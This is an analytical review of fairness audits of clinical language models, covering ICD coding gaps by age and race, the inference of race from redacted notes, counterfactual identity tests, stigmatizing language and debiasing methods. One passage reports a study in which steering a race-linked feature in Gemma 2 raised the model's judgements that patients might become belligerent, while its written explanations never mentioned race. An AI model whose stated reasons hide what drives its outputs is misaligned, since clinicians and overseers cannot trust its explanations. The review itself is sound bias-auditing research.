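| 18 to 29 | 7.45 | 27.47 | 44.30 | 33.91 | 95.16 |
| 30 to 49 | 20.11 | 18.13 | 54.99 | 44.83 | 94.82 |
| 50 to 69 | 40.05 | 8.64 | 59.65 | 45.71 | 93.92 |
| 70 to 89 | 29.06 | 4.82 | 63.07 | 45.50 | 93.57 |
| 90 and over | 3.33 | 3.19 | 63.41 | 43.79 | 93.37 |

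Exact match, which Jones and colleagues call accuracy, is the share of notes for which the model gets all 100 yes/no decisions right. This share is almost nine times as high for the youngest patients as for the oldest.

Micro-F1 gives partial credit. It pools every pairing of a patient with a code and counts the codes correctly assigned ($TP$), wrongly assigned ($FP$) and missed ($FN$):

$$\text{micro-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

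The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Codes that the model correctly leaves out do not count toward it. The score is highest for the oldest patients, 19 points above the score for the youngest.

Macro-F1 is the average of each code's F1 score, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. It is lowest for the youngest patients and highest for those in the middle age groups.

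The number of codes per patient can by itself produce the opposite trends in exact match and micro-F1. In an invented example, a model finds 60% of the codes that apply and wrongly assigns 1% of those that don't, and these rates are the same for two groups of patients.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Codes that apply, out of 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Codes found | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Codes missed | 0.8 | 3.2 |
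| Codes wrongly assigned | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Exact match | 13% | 0.7% |
| Micro-F1 | 57% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the errors are independent, the chance that the model gets every code right is 0.6² × 0.99⁹⁸ for a younger patient and 0.6⁸ × 0.99⁹² for an older one. The older patient's chance is lower because there are more codes to miss. Micro-F1 is higher for the older patient because the model assigns four times as many correct codes but about as many false ones.

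*An exploratory data analysis* (Shim, Lowet and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of codes per note rose with age in MIMIC-III, a set of records from Boston. Its model was a convolutional network rather than a language model. The micro-F1 was 53.9% at ages 18 to 29 and 67.1% at 90 and over, a pattern much like GatorTron's. The model missed 46% of the youngest group's codes and 34% of the oldest group's, but wrongly assigned more codes to the oldest.

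GatorTron's AUC, which here measures how often the model ranks a code that applies above one that does not, was 1.8 points lower in the oldest group than in the youngest. The share of wrongly ordered pairs was over a third higher (6.63% against 4.84%). Case mix could explain the decline. A model can rule out most of the 100 codes for a 25-year-old, but many 85-year-olds have some heart or kidney disease, and the model must identify which. NYUTron's AUC for readmission also fell with age.

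The most relevant measure depends on how a hospital uses the model. If the hospital sends the codes to billing unchecked, exact match matters, and older patients' records will more often contain an error. If a coder reviews a list of suggested codes, micro-F1 is more informative, and the list will tend to be better for older patients.

Jones and colleagues report in their table that the youngest group had the highest AUC and patients aged 90 and over the lowest for all three models. This contradicts their text, where they write that the youngest group scored lowest, and the oldest highest, on every measure except accuracy.

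The published precision and recall for GatorTron's youngest group, 34.54% and 22.89%, are both below the group's micro-F1 of 44.30%. An F1 score always lies between the precision and recall used to calculate it, so these two figures must have been averaged differently. They are consistent with averaging over patients. Software that averages this way usually records zero recall for a patient who has none of the 100 codes, even if the model correctly assigns none, whereas exact match counts that prediction as correct. Some of the youngest group's low recall may therefore come from correct predictions.

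### Small differences by race

GatorTron's micro-F1 was 60.97% for Black patients, 60.46% for White patients, 60.26% for Hispanic patients and 58.72% for Asian patients. Exact match nearly reverses this order, with Asian patients highest at 16.70% and White patients lowest at 9.63%. AUC was highest for Hispanic patients.

The number of codes again fits the pattern. Asian women had an average of 3.9 of the 100 codes and Asian men 5.0, compared with 5.6 for White women and 6.2 for White men. Insurance, which is closely tied to age, also matters. Among patients with Medicare, GatorTron's micro-F1 was slightly higher for Asian patients (62.95%) than for White patients (62.14%). But only 22% of Asian patients had Medicare, compared with 45% of White patients, and scores were lower for patients with other insurance. Among patients without Medicare, GatorTron still scored about 1.5 points lower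 for Asian patients than for White patients with the same type of insurance. These subgroups are small, with only about 260 test notes on Asian patients with Medicare.

Other audits do not show a consistent disadvantage for Asian patients. In the study by Shim's group, micro-F1 was 64.7% for Asian patients and 64.3% for White patients, and the differences by ethnicity were not significant. *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?* (Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024) tested two models fine-tuned on the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III. GatorTron scored 74% for White, Black and Asian patients and 72% for Hispanic patients. Meditron, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, scored 63% for Asian patients and 67% to 68% for the others. That gap could easily be chance, since perhaps 45 of the about 1,700 test notes were on Asian patients.

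Jones and colleagues also found a lower micro-F1 for patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, than for those with Medicare (56.21% against 62.06% with GatorTron). They suggest that socioeconomic factors may play a role. The median age was 48 in the Medicaid group and 72 in the Medicare group, so the difference may largely reflect the same age pattern. Shim's group had warned of this overlap between age and insurance type two years earlier.

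### Adding up the gaps

To summarise unfairness in one number, Jones and colleagues use the equality difference. For a measure $m$ and a set of groups $G$, it adds up the distance between each group's score $P_{g,m}$ and the score for all patients, $P_m$:

$$ED_m = \sum_{g \in G} \left|P_{g,m} - P_m\right|$$

GatorTron's overall micro-F1 was 60.36%, so the equality difference for age is

$$16.06 + 5.37 + 0.71 + 2.71 + 3.05 = 27.90$$

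The last two terms come from patients over 70, who scored better than average. The formula counts their advantage as unfairness, just as it does the disadvantage of young patients. A hospital could cut 5.76 points from the total by making the model worse for everyone over 70, and a large improvement for patients over 90 would raise the total.

The total also grows with the number of groups. If the researchers had split the youngest group into ages 18 to 23 and 24 to 29, and the model had scored 44.30% in both, the total would have risen from 27.90 to 43.96 without any change in the predictions. This makes it hard to compare two sexes with five age groups. Dividing by the number of groups corrects for this, and weighting each group by its share of patients also stops small groups from dominating:

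| GatorTron, micro-F1 | Groups | Equality difference | Average per group | Weighted by patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Race | 5 | 4.07 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Insurance | 3 | 7.36 | 2.45 | 1.80 |
| Age | 5 | 27.90 | 5.58 | 3.45 |

Age has the widest gaps by all three calculations, so this finding does not depend on the formula's flaws. But the figure does not show which patients are worse off. For AUC, the equality difference by age is 3.29, and older patients are the ones who score below average.

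### Similarity to the majority as a cause

Patients aged 90 and over made up 3% of the data and had the highest micro-F1, so a group's size does not determine its score. Jones and colleagues propose that a model does well for patients whose diagnoses resemble those of the majority, because it mostly learns the majority's patterns.

To test this, they listed the share of patients in each group who had each of the 100 codes, then calculated the cosine distance between that list and the one for the whole test set. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means the same mix of diagnoses. The distance was 0.357 for ages 18 to 29, 0.095 for ages 30 to 49, 0.092 for ages 90 and over, and below 0.06 for every group by sex, race or insurance.

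With Clinical Longformer, distance had a nearly perfect linear correlation with macro-F1 (−0.973) and a weaker correlation with micro-F1 (−0.806). The correlation between macro-F1 and a group's share of the data was not significant (0.371).

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the 16 points behind them overlap. One point covers the whole test set and the other 15 cover groups by sex, age, race and insurance, so every patient appears in five points. A significance test assumes independent observations, so the published p-value, below one in a billion, means little.

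Much of the result also depends on one group, patients aged 18 to 29. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published figures weakens from −0.973 to about −0.77 for macro-F1, and from −0.806 to about −0.15 for micro-F1. The link with micro-F1 is so weak because the 30-to-49 and over-90 groups are about equally far from the average mix of diagnoses, but Longformer's micro-F1 was 66.29% for the younger group and 74.06% for the older one.

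The link between distance and macro-F1 may partly result from how they are calculated. Some of the 100 diagnoses are rare in people under 30. A code's F1 score is unreliable when a group has only a few cases, and software usually records it as zero when there are none. Missing codes therefore lower macro-F1 and also increase the distance.

Jones and colleagues repeated the analysis with groups that do not overlap. The correlation between distance and macro-F1 was −0.705 across 15 combinations of insurance and race, which was significant, and −0.606 across 10 combinations of race and sex, which was not quite significant. Neither set showed a significant correlation with micro-F1. These results support a moderate relationship for macro-F1, although both scores and distances are noisier for small subgroups. For AUC, Jones and colleagues report a correlation of −0.794 across the 16 points, but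 the AUCs they publish yield about +0.4.

Shim's group had found a similar correlation in MIMIC-III, −0.95, between distance and an F1 score averaged over patients. They measured distance differently, by comparing each patient's own codes with the overall average and then averaging the results. This distance depends heavily on how many codes a patient has. If all 50 codes in their study were equally common, a patient with $k$ codes would be at a distance of

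$$1 - \sqrt{k/50}$$

from the average, which is 0.86 for one code and 0.55 for ten. The actual averages were 0.746 for ages 18 to 29 and 0.560 for 90 and over. The correlation may therefore largely reflect higher F1 scores for patients with more codes, for the reason given in the invented example. The measure Jones and colleagues used avoids this problem, because doubling the frequency of every code in a group leaves the cosine unchanged.

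The results also do not rule out an effect of group size. White patients make up 69% of the patients here, and a group that large will almost inevitably resemble the whole, so size and similarity are hard to separate in one hospital's data. An experiment could add young patients to the training set while keeping the mix of diagnoses fixed, then change the mix while keeping the number of young patients fixed.

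If similarity matters, the choice of training hospital could affect the gaps, because it determines which diagnoses are typical. A model trained at a trauma centre with many young patients might perform relatively better on younger patients. Adding more hospitals would help only if their patients had a different mix of diagnoses.

### Reading more of each note

Clinical Longformer was the most accurate of the three models and had the smallest gaps in micro-F1 by age and race:

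| | ClinicalBERT | GatorTron | Clinical Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum tokens | 512 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Micro-F1, all patients (%) | 55.94 | 60.36 | 70.77 |
| Micro-F1, ages 18 to 29 (%) | 38.15 | 44.30 | 59.18 |
| Micro-F1, 90 and over (%) | 59.16 | 63.41 | 74.06 |
| Equality difference by age, micro-F1 | 31.38 | 27.90 | 22.51 |
| Equality difference by race, micro-F1 | 5.52 | 4.07 | 2.80 |
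| Equality difference by age, exact match | 37.83 | 39.31 | 41.78 |
| Equality difference by age, recall | 53.49 | 52.92 | 54.52 |

Longer input is a plausible reason for the higher accuracy, because discharge summaries often list the final diagnoses near the end, and a 512-token limit would usually cut them off.

It is less clear that longer input made the model fairer. Gaps tend to shrink when a model improves for everyone and scores move closer to 100%. Longformer's shortfall from a perfect micro-F1 was 27% smaller than GatorTron's in the youngest group and 29% smaller in the oldest, so the two age groups benefited about equally. GatorTron also had smaller gaps than ClinicalBERT, although both models have the same input limit. By exact match and recall, Longformer's gaps by age were slightly wider.

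If truncation caused the age gap, the age groups with the longest notes should gain most from a higher token limit. Shim and colleagues found that notes in MIMIC-III were longest at ages 50 to 69, but in MIMIC-IV the gain from GatorTron to Longformer was 10 points in that age group and 15 in the youngest. Longformer also differs from the other models in ways besides its token limit. Running it once with 512 tokens and once with 4,096 would isolate the effect of length.

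### Coding across a whole region

Wide gaps also appear in a model trained on many hospitals. In *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026) used 5.8 million records on 1.8 million patients from hospitals across eastern Denmark, covering nearly all specialties. Overall micro-F1 was 71.8%, but F1 ranged from 53% to 91% between specialties and was higher where diagnoses have well-defined criteria. Training on one hospital's records cannot have caused this 38-point range.

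The Danish model's micro-F1 is almost the same as Longformer's in Boston, but its exact match is 54.6%, compared with 12.7% for Longformer. The Danish records have about two codes per case. The tasks also differ in other ways, for example in that the Danish model chooses from far more codes, but the contrast again shows how strongly exact match depends on the number of codes to find.

Edin and colleagues also found that many of the model's apparent errors were gaps in the records. They reviewed cases where the model found signs of suicide-related behaviour, weight disorders or high blood pressure but the hospital had recorded no code, and the model was right in 76% to 86% of them. (Two of the team work for Corti, which sells coding software.) Danish hospitals are paid mainly for the primary diagnosis, so they have little reason to record others. A model trained on such records learns to recognise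 the condition, but also learns that coders often leave it out. For the suicide-related codes, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the share of recorded cases found from 21% to 65%.

Missing codes could distort comparisons by age, because older patients have more secondary diagnoses that coders can miss. The problem may be smaller in Boston, since American hospitals usually employ specialist coders and are paid for all diagnoses. Edin and colleagues report no results by age or race, so the effect on any group is unknown.

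The Danish model also picked up local coding habits. The hospital sometimes coded heart failure when the notes contained no clear evidence of it. In specialties where this happened regularly, the model learned to predict the code from administrative details in the note. Those predictions could be wrong at a hospital with different paperwork.

### When the reference list is short

Scores fall with age in *EarlyDx*, the opposite of the micro-F1 pattern in the Jones study. Both use MIMIC-IV, but the tasks differ. In *EarlyDx*, the systems write diagnoses in free text from what was known at admission, and the main score counts only diagnoses that a specific finding at that time directly supports. About a third of the recorded diagnoses meet that condition, and patients have fewer than two recorded diagnoses on average.

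The short reference list may contribute to the decline. A system that correctly infers a long-standing illness from an older patient's medication can still lose points, because indirect evidence is not enough for the main score. Older patients usually have more such illnesses. *EarlyDx* reports that leaving these predictions out did not change the ranking of the systems, but the ranking does not show whether the age gap would narrow.

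### Attempts to change the models

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *A Novel Method to Metigate Demographic and Expert Bias in ICD Coding*, tried to stop models from assigning a code mainly because of a patient's age or sex. Their model calculates a score $Z_K$ from the note and the demographic details together, and a score $Z_D$ from the demographic details alone. A third score, $Z_E$, comes from giving equal weight to several parts of the network that stand for different departments, whether or not they are relevant. The final score subtracts the part that the model could have predicted without weighing the note properly, where $\sigma$ converts a score to a value between 0 and 1:

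$$Z_f = \sigma(Z_K + Z_D + Z_E) - \sigma(Z_D + Z_E)$$

In one example, an existing model wrongly gave an 84-year-old woman a code for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat common in old age, but the adjusted version did not.

Overall accuracy on MIMIC-III rose slightly or stayed the same. With the 50 most frequent codes, the adjustment raised the weakest model's micro-F1 from 60.3% to 62.2% and left the strongest at 71.7%. Zhang and Wang do not report results by age or sex, so there is no evidence that the adjustment narrowed a gap. The adjustment could also remove useful information, because age can help identify atrial fibrillation when a note is ambiguous.

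Training with differential privacy widened some gaps. Dadsetan and colleagues used this method, which adds random noise and limits the influence of each training note, so that the finished model would reveal little about any one patient. GatorTron's micro-F1 dropped from 73.6% to 27.2%, and its recall, previously equal for men and women, became 3.4 points lower for women. A gap also opened between White patients (29%) and Asian patients (22%), but Meditron's scores by race became more equal, at 30% to 32%.

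Newer systems cover far more diagnoses than the 50 or 100 codes in these audits. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) presents language model agents that follow the official coding guidelines and can assign any of more than 70,000 ICD-10 codes. The agents achieved the best results so far on rare diagnoses, while fine-tuned classifiers remained better on common ones. This wider coverage could matter most for patients whose illnesses are unusual for their hospital, since an audit limited to the most frequent codes leaves out many of their diagnoses.

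## What models infer when race is removed from, changed in or added to the record

Staff may write less, or write differently, about some groups of patients, which could make a model less accurate for them. Notes may leave out warning signs or use words that are less informative for one group. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "noncompliant", which helps to predict a patient's outcome if the doctor means a missed appointment, but less so if it is a stereotyped judgement. Even if nobody mentions race, notes may contain enough clues for a model to infer it and copy unequal treatment.

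### Nursing notes without mentions of race

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether deleting mentions of race from clinical notes hides a patient's race from a model. They used 668,768 nursing notes on 28,032 Black and White patients at Beth Israel in Boston, taken from MIMIC-III, and about 3.6 million nursing notes on 29,807 such patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York.

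To find the words to delete, the team trained a simple model to predict race from word counts and checked which words most affected its predictions. They then removed "Black", "White", "African", "African-American", "Caucasian" and "Creole". From the Columbia notes, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that pointed to race, such as Harlem.

Models trained on the remaining text could still tell Black from White patients. The best one combined two methods based on word counts and used all of a patient's notes together. Its AUC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. SciBERT, which the team fine-tuned on the Boston notes only, did no better.

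Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure for Black patients. "Mongolian" also pointed to Black patients. It came from "Mongolian spot", a birthmark more common in babies with darker skin, and a fifth of the Boston patients were infants. Other clues were personal, such as "Baptist" for Black patients in New York and "Russian" for White patients in both cities. When the team deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC in Boston fell only to 0.73.

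Words about skin, such as "reddened", "pale" and "bruising", were strong signs that a patient was White. Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason for such symptoms to be rarer in Black patients, and suggest that nurses may overlook skin damage on darker skin, though the notes alone are not enough to confirm this. If so, a model that predicts pressure sores would have fewer warning signs to use for Black patients, and training it on more hospitals' notes might not help, because the pattern appeared in both cities.

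Differences in tone are harder to interpret. The word "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients in Boston. But nurses also use the word in the phrase "difficult stick", for a patient whose veins are hard to find. That phrase was more than twice as common for Black patients.

The team also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten Boston patients, five Black and five White, from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and said they were guessing in about three-quarters of cases. Adam and colleagues conclude that human reviewers would probably not notice if a model relied on race. However, this test does not show that models are better than physicians at inferring race, because the team had chosen notes of varying difficulty for the model. The model got four right and four wrong and was unsure about two, so it would have scored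 about 50% on the same ten notes.

Newer models also link notes to race through indirect clues. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found explicit mentions of race in only 4.3% of the MIMIC-III discharge summaries they used. They studied two versions of Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. One feature activated on the words "African American" and also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The strength of its activation alone distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller version and 0.72 in the larger one.

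When Ahsan and Wallace artificially strengthened this feature, the share of patients whom Gemma 2 judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version of the model and 80 in the larger one. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race. The size of the increase is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how far to strengthen the feature partly by how many "yes" answers this produced. But since Gemma 2 is a general-purpose model, the result suggests that such associations can arise without training on one hospital's records.

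### Copying an unequal treatment decision

A model that can infer race may reproduce unequal treatment. Adam and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with real Boston notes and an invented treatment. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly chose half of them to have a condition that called for the treatment. They then assigned the treatment to a larger share of eligible White patients than eligible Black patients (80% versus 70% in one version).

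A logistic regression learned to predict the treatment from the condition and the redacted notes. When the training data had a 10-point gap, the model recommended the treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients. With a 30-point gap, it did so nearly 10 points less often. The model reproduced about a third of the gap, probably because it could infer race only imperfectly.

In the simulation, race was the only thing in the notes that affected the decision. Real treatment decisions also depend on many medical details, so a model could pass on a quite different share of the bias. As with other biased labels, a standard accuracy test might not reveal the bias.

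### Changing the identity stated in a note

In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) measured how much a stated identity affects predictions by altering 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III. They made one version of the whole set for each gender, age or ethnicity, changing or adding only the relevant words. They compared the average predictions of three BERT-type models that were pretrained differently but fine-tuned on the same Boston notes.

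The models' average predicted risk of death in hospital, in per cent, was:

| Identity stated in every note | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethnicity | 33.3 | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| White | 32.9 | 23.5 | 11.9 |
| African American | 32.9 | 23.9 | 11.6 |
| Hispanic | 33.1 | 23.7 | 11.8 |
| Asian | 33.0 | 23.8 | 11.8 |
| Female | 33.5 | 23.9 | 11.9 |
| Male | 33.3 | 24.5 | 12.1 |
| Transgender | 32.6 | 22.9 | 11.7 |

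Changing one ethnicity to another moved the average risk by at most 0.4 points. The largest effect was in CORe, where replacing "male" with "transgender" lowered the average risk by 1.6 points. Only seven training notes mentioned a transgender patient, and van Aken and colleagues suggest that the risk fell because most of these patients were young. The average risk for the same patients ranged from 12% to 33% depending on the model, a far larger difference than any change in stated identity produced. Individual patients' risks may have changed more than these averages, since increases and decreases can cancel out.

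Predicted diagnoses shifted more noticeably. PubMedBERT gave higher probabilities of high blood pressure and drug abuse when the note described the patient as African American. CORe and, to a lesser extent, BioBERT gave lower probabilities for many diagnoses, which could lead doctors using them to overlook illnesses in Black patients.

The models also differed in how they used age. CORe's predicted risk of death closely followed the death rates by age in the training data, while BioBERT's hardly changed until patients were over 90. All three models learned from the same hospital's outcomes, so the differences must come largely from pretraining. Some predictions jumped between neighbouring ages. For example, the models gave a higher risk of irregular heartbeat at 73 than at 74, which suggests they treated ages as separate words rather than points on a scale.

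Such tests depend on explicit labels. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a test of general-purpose models, notes that real records seldom open with a phrase like "a 38-year-old Black woman", and that clues such as dialect, address and insurance need separate tests.

### Why a shifted prediction is not a performance gap

Van Aken's group deliberately did not check the altered predictions against what happened to the patients. Their results therefore show how a stated identity shifts predictions, but not whether the models are less accurate for any patient group, since a model can have either problem without the other.

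In an invented example, a model flags a patient as likely to develop a pressure sore whenever the notes mention reddened skin, and uses no other information. There are 100 White and 100 Black patients, and 20 in each group will develop a sore. Nurses have noted redness for 18 of the 20 White patients, for 10 of the 20 Black patients and for nobody else. The true positive rate is 90% for White patients and 50% for Black patients, and the AUCs are 0.95 and 0.75. Yet changing "White" to "Black" in a note would not change any prediction.

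A model's prediction can also shift when a patient's age is changed, even though the model is accurate for each age group. Suppose that 10% of 60-year-olds and 20% of 80-year-olds die, and that their notes are identical except for age. A model that predicts 10% and 20% shifts by 10 percentage points when someone changes the age, but its risks are correct for both groups. A model that ignored age and predicted 15% for everyone would not shift, but it would be off by 5 percentage points in both groups.

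Because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, it may not reveal a harmful shift in predicted risk either. If a model wrongly cut every Black patient's predicted risk by a tenth, the AUC among Black patients would stay the same, but the model would miss more of those who needed help if one threshold applied to all patients.

NYUTron's low AUC for patients in their eighties therefore does not show that the age in the note affects its predictions, and BioBERT's insensitivity to age does not show that it predicts death equally well for young and old patients.

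### Adding gender and race to intensive care data

Karim, Pias and colleagues measured accuracy by group in *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*. Their method, DiffImp, trains a model without demographic details, trains it again with gender, race or both, and compares the results. They predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-III and from eICU, a database covering many hospitals.

The input was 17 measurements, such as blood pressure and temperature, from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, rather than clinical notes. For BERT, the team averaged each measurement over each of four 12-hour periods and wrote the averages as text. They compared BERT with two much smaller networks that used the numbers directly: an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step, and a transformer trained from scratch.

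Adding demographic details did not consistently raise or lower recall, the main measure, which here is the share of deaths that the model predicted. In MIMIC-III, it raised BERT's recall from 0.52 to 0.55 but lowered the LSTM's from 0.62 to 0.56 and the transformer's from 0.58 to 0.52. In eICU, BERT's recall fell from 0.49 to 0.40, while recall rose by 0.04 for the other two models when the team added both gender and race.

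The largest changes were for small patient groups in MIMIC-III. When the team added race, the LSTM's recall for Asian patients fell from 0.79 to 0.46, and the transformer's recall for Hispanic patients fell from 0.90 to 0.60. BERT's recall also fell for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and rose slightly for White patients.

These figures rest on very few deaths. Based on the published proportions, I estimate that the test set had 87 Asian patients, about 11 of whom died, and about 120 Hispanic patients, about 9 of whom died. Each of the two large drops amounts to three or four patients. The results are averages of three training runs, and Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were not statistically significant.

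The threshold may explain part of the change. The team chose a new one for each version of a model, and it was generally higher when the team added demographic details. A higher threshold lowers recall by itself.

Retraining alone also changes some predictions, as Amir's group had found with MIMIC-III. Training two versions without demographic details, from different random starting points, would show how much of the change is unrelated to race or gender.

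### ClinicalBERT's associations and the notes behind them

If a model links a group of patients with certain words, the link may come from its training notes or from somewhere else. Soetan tried to determine which was the case for ClinicalBERT, using a fill-in-the-blank test like the one by Zhang and colleagues. Soetan took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, such as "The patient requested not to unwrap", and added a description such as "Black male" or "Asian female". Soetan then hid a word such as "requested" and compared its probability with its probability when the patient was described as a White man.

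The comparison text also came from MIMIC-III, ClinicalBERT's pretraining data. Soetan calculated how often each word occurred in notes on White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, and checked whether the model's associations differed between groups in the same direction. In 21 of 32 significant cases (65.6%), they did not. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in those on White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

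The count of 32 is doubtful, because the paper's tables list only 17 significant associations and its detailed comparison with the notes includes words such as "cooperative", for which no difference was significant. The published word frequencies can be used to check 16 of the 17 associations, and 13 of those contradict the notes. The published data therefore still show a mismatch, even if the count of 32 is wrong.

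But the sample of notes appears to have been very small. Soetan gives the frequencies per 10,000 words, but the figures for Hispanic patients are all multiples of 4.17, and one twenty-fourth is 4.17%, so they look like percentages of 24 notes. The figures for the other groups fit 21 notes on Asian patients, 130 on Black patients and 890 on White patients, out of the two million notes in MIMIC-III. If so, adding or removing one note would reverse the direction of the comparison for 7 of the 13 contradictions.

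Soetan's results show, at most, that the model did not simply copy the notes. Soetan concludes that the model amplifies bias, but amplification would mean repeating the notes' association in a stronger form, and Soetan counts only associations that point in the opposite direction.

ClinicalBERT's associations could instead come from BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical papers. Some versions of ClinicalBERT started from BioBERT, according to *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019). Repeating the test with BioBERT would show which associations existed before training on the Boston notes. Soetan also points out that explicit descriptions like the ones in the test may be rare in MIMIC-III, so ClinicalBERT may have been trained on few of them.

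### Stigmatizing language

Researchers have also studied words that may express a negative judgement of the patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) distinguishes language that blames patients for their condition, casts doubt on what they report, or portrays them as unpleasant. Liu and colleagues tested whether such words affect predictions of death made from MIMIC-III notes. They trained a transformer from scratch, so that earlier training on hospital notes could not influence the result, and used a list of keywords such as "abuser", "combative" and "noncompliant".

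The keywords appeared in 24.2% of notes on Black patients and 22.4% of notes on White patients. Liu's group found that adding a statement that the patient was Black lowered the predicted probability of death by 15.97%, while describing the patient as Caucasian had almost no effect. In a separate test on notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care, the F1 scores for Black and White patients differed by 2.97%. When the team removed the keywords from the training notes, this gap shrank to 0.05%.

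This is some of the most direct evidence that the wording of notes can contribute to a racial gap. But the list also includes words that are often neutral, such as "narcotics", "habit" and "compliance". In intensive care, "compliance" can mean how easily a patient's lungs stretch. Part of the effect may therefore have nothing to do with stigma.

Which uses of a word are stigmatizing depends on the context. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, compared obstetric notes from Mount Sinai in New York with discharge summaries from several specialties at Beth Israel. They selected short passages around 55 keywords, and three clinicians labelled each passage:

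| | Mount Sinai, obstetrics | Beth Israel, several specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 1,015 | 275 |
| Neutral | 54% | 60% |
| Stigmatizing | 18.7% | 26.9% |
| Privileging (favourable to the patient) | 26.9% | 12.7% |

At both hospitals, more than half of the passages were neutral. The word "difficult" was neutral in a Mount Sinai passage about the delivery of a baby, but stigmatizing in a Beth Israel passage that called a patient a "difficult historian", meaning someone from whom it is hard to get a medical history. The team drew passages at random at Mount Sinai but took five for every keyword at Beth Israel, which gave rare, harsh words more weight in the Beth Israel sample. The two hospitals' percentages therefore can't be compared fairly.

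Landi and colleagues then trained models to assign these labels. GatorTron's F1 score was 0.96 on Mount Sinai notes after fine-tuning there, but 0.66 on Beth Israel notes. Fine-tuned on the Beth Israel passages, it scored 0.80 there and 0.71 at Mount Sinai. The team describes these drops as 44% and 11% and concludes that a variety of specialties matters more than the hospital. (The 44% seems to be relative to the lower score. Calculated in the same way as the 11%, it would be 31%.)

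That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The two versions did almost equally well on unfamiliar notes, with scores of 0.66 and 0.71, and the drops differ mainly because one version scored much higher at its own hospital. All the Mount Sinai notes came from obstetrics, so the comparison changes both the hospital and the specialty, as Landi and colleagues acknowledge. Testing on obstetric notes from a second hospital, or on notes from other departments at Mount Sinai, would separate the two effects.

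## Training models to treat groups more equally: a Toronto study and a study of generated medical text

Developers can also try to narrow performance gaps by changing the training objective. One method adds a penalty when a model's error rates differ between groups. Another concentrates training on the cases the model handles worst. Both have narrowed gaps in some models, but the penalty has often lowered accuracy.

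A Toronto study, *Integration of fairness-awareness into clinical language processing models* (February 2026), tested a penalty on an unusual task, predicting patients' race from clinical notes. University Health Network, a Toronto hospital group where the first author works, summarised the study in *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*. One of the authors also discusses it in *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*. Both accounts describe the results but don't give the number of patients, the sizes of the racial groups or any scores.

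### Why predict a patient's race?

A hospital can't check whether a model works equally well for Black and White patients unless it knows patients' race, and many records don't state it. *Assessing the capture of sociodemographic information in electronic medical records* (Abulibdeh, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 4,375 adult patients of family doctors in Ontario. The summary sections stated race for only 62 of them (1.4%). Of these, 32 were White, 11 were Asian and fewer than five were Black, far too few to compare a model's accuracy between groups. The free-text notes, which the team did not search, may mention race more often.

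The main objection is that race is a social category, and an algorithm that infers it could reinforce categories that medicine has often misused. In the post, the author acknowledges this risk but argues that ignoring race would leave inequalities unmeasured.

Inferred labels can also be wrong, especially for small groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of large datasets that assigned race in various ways, including statistical estimation. The datasets misclassified over 80% of the people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Estimates can be much better for larger groups. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* had no race or ethnicity for 45% of patients and estimated it from names and addresses. In the same researchers' earlier work, this method had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97 for the four groups they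 studied.

An audit that uses predicted race can miss much of the gap in a model's performance between groups, even when the race predictor is fairly accurate. In an invented example, 900 White and 100 Black patients return to hospital, and a readmission model flags 80% of the White patients and 60% of the Black patients. A race predictor labels 90% of each group correctly, so it labels 180 patients as Black, 90 of whom are White. The audit would find a true positive rate of 70% for patients labeled Black and almost 80% for patients labeled White, about half of the real gap.

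This example assumes that the predictor's errors are random. In practice, patients with detailed notes are probably easier to label, and the readmission model may also work better for them. An audit could then overstate or understate the gap.

Asking patients about their race avoids the problem. Abulibdeh's team cites a survey at a Toronto family clinic that asked about race, among other things, and received valid answers 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the question. But a survey cannot fill in the records of patients who have died or moved away.

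### A network that follows the structure of the record

The Toronto team compared transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, with a hierarchical convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters along a text, and each filter learns to respond to certain short sequences of words. A hierarchical one typically condenses each note into a list of numbers, combines the lists from one visit, and then combines the visits into a single list for the patient. A final layer uses that list to make the prediction.

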